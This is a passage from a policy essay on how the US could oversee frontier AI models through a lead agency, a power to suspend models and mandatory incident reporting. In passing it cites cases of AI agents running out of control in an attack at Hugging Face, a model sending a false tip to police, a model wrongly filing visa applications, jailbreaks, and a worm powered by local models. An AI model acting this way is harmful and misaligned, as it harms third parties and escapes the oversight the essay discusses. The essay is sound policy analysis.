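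A lead department with specialist partners would be quicker to set up. Congress could require Commerce to assess every frontier model above some threshold and require other departments to help within fixed deadlines. In the pathogen case, Health might have 14 days to give a written opinion, and Commerce would have to respond in writing if it disagreed. This resembles the coordination Freeman and Rossi recommend. The arrangement would leave the NSA's and Energy's secrets where they are and make each partner's work visible, so each would be less tempted to leave the work to the others.

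The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the Department of Energy the main evaluator, but a lead department needs power over developers as well as the right to test their models. Without that power, Commerce would know that a model could design viruses and still have to ask the company to delay its release.

### A power to stop a model

The government already stops AI models, which is the best reason to write the power into law. In June it did so under an export statute without publishing a standard, and its reasons were partly unclear even to the company. A new statute could protect both companies and the public by requiring evidence of a specific danger, limiting the first suspension to perhaps 30 days, and letting the developer appeal quickly to a court.

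Anthropic's objection to the June order still deserves an answer. The company said that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases industry-wide. Almost every model has some jailbreak, so a statute would have to set a higher threshold, such as a substantial increase in an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

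Officials might also use a new power to suspend models against a company they disliked. A judge found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Court review would reduce the risk of such abuse but not remove it, since a company can lose many customers during even a short suspension.

A power limited to releases would solve the pathogen case but not the internal model case. It wouldn't have helped at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not releasing them. Congress would have to let officials suspend training, testing and internal use too. Christiano wants the industry to slow down now until it has the security and governance it needs to slow down later. Officials can't slow a system's development if they may regulate it only once it is on sale. A lead department with this wider power would cover more of the four cases than any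 other remedy, though it still couldn't recover stolen weights.

### A duty to report incidents

Incident reporting deals with the step that failed first at Hugging Face, and it doesn't require Congress to agree on how dangerous AI is. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says companies have been slow to notice or disclose what their agents do. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach. The writer helps run a security company, so he has an interest in the problem, but these are long delays.

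A reporting deadline would help only after a company noticed an incident, so the law would also have to require monitoring. Otherwise, companies that monitored less carefully would have fewer incidents to report.

Reports of near misses are useful too, because they show which safeguards keep almost failing. But Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use a candid report as evidence of what a company knew and when. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies could similarly report to CAISSI, with limits on how the FTC and prosecutors could use the reports.

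A reporting duty that covered only frontier developers would miss some dangers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The developer of a downloadable model may never learn what people do with it, so victims and users also need a way to report incidents.

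Reporting would bring the FBI into a theft of model weights sooner and help officials learn about internal models. Covering the virus-designing model is harder because nothing has happened yet, so the law would have to make an alarming test result reportable. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory national rules that include incident reporting, so this remedy may face less industry resistance than a power to stop models.

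### Keeping the present arrangement

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to how quickly it worked in 2026. Officials restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic reported 20 visa applications that its model had wrongly filed on a live State Department website. Three agencies wrote detailed practices for runaway agents less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The agencies can revise these practices whenever the technology changes, whereas a statute drafted in the spring of 2026 might have dealt only with hacking.

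Informal pressure can also produce commitments that resemble regulation. When Commerce lifted its restrictions on June 30, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

But those promises bind only one company, and officials obtained them by blocking its best products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government "picking the customers". A law could at least set out how officials choose them. The current arrangement also relies on developers to be candid about their own models. If a developer found that its unreleased model could design a dangerous virus, it would have no general federal duty to tell anyone.
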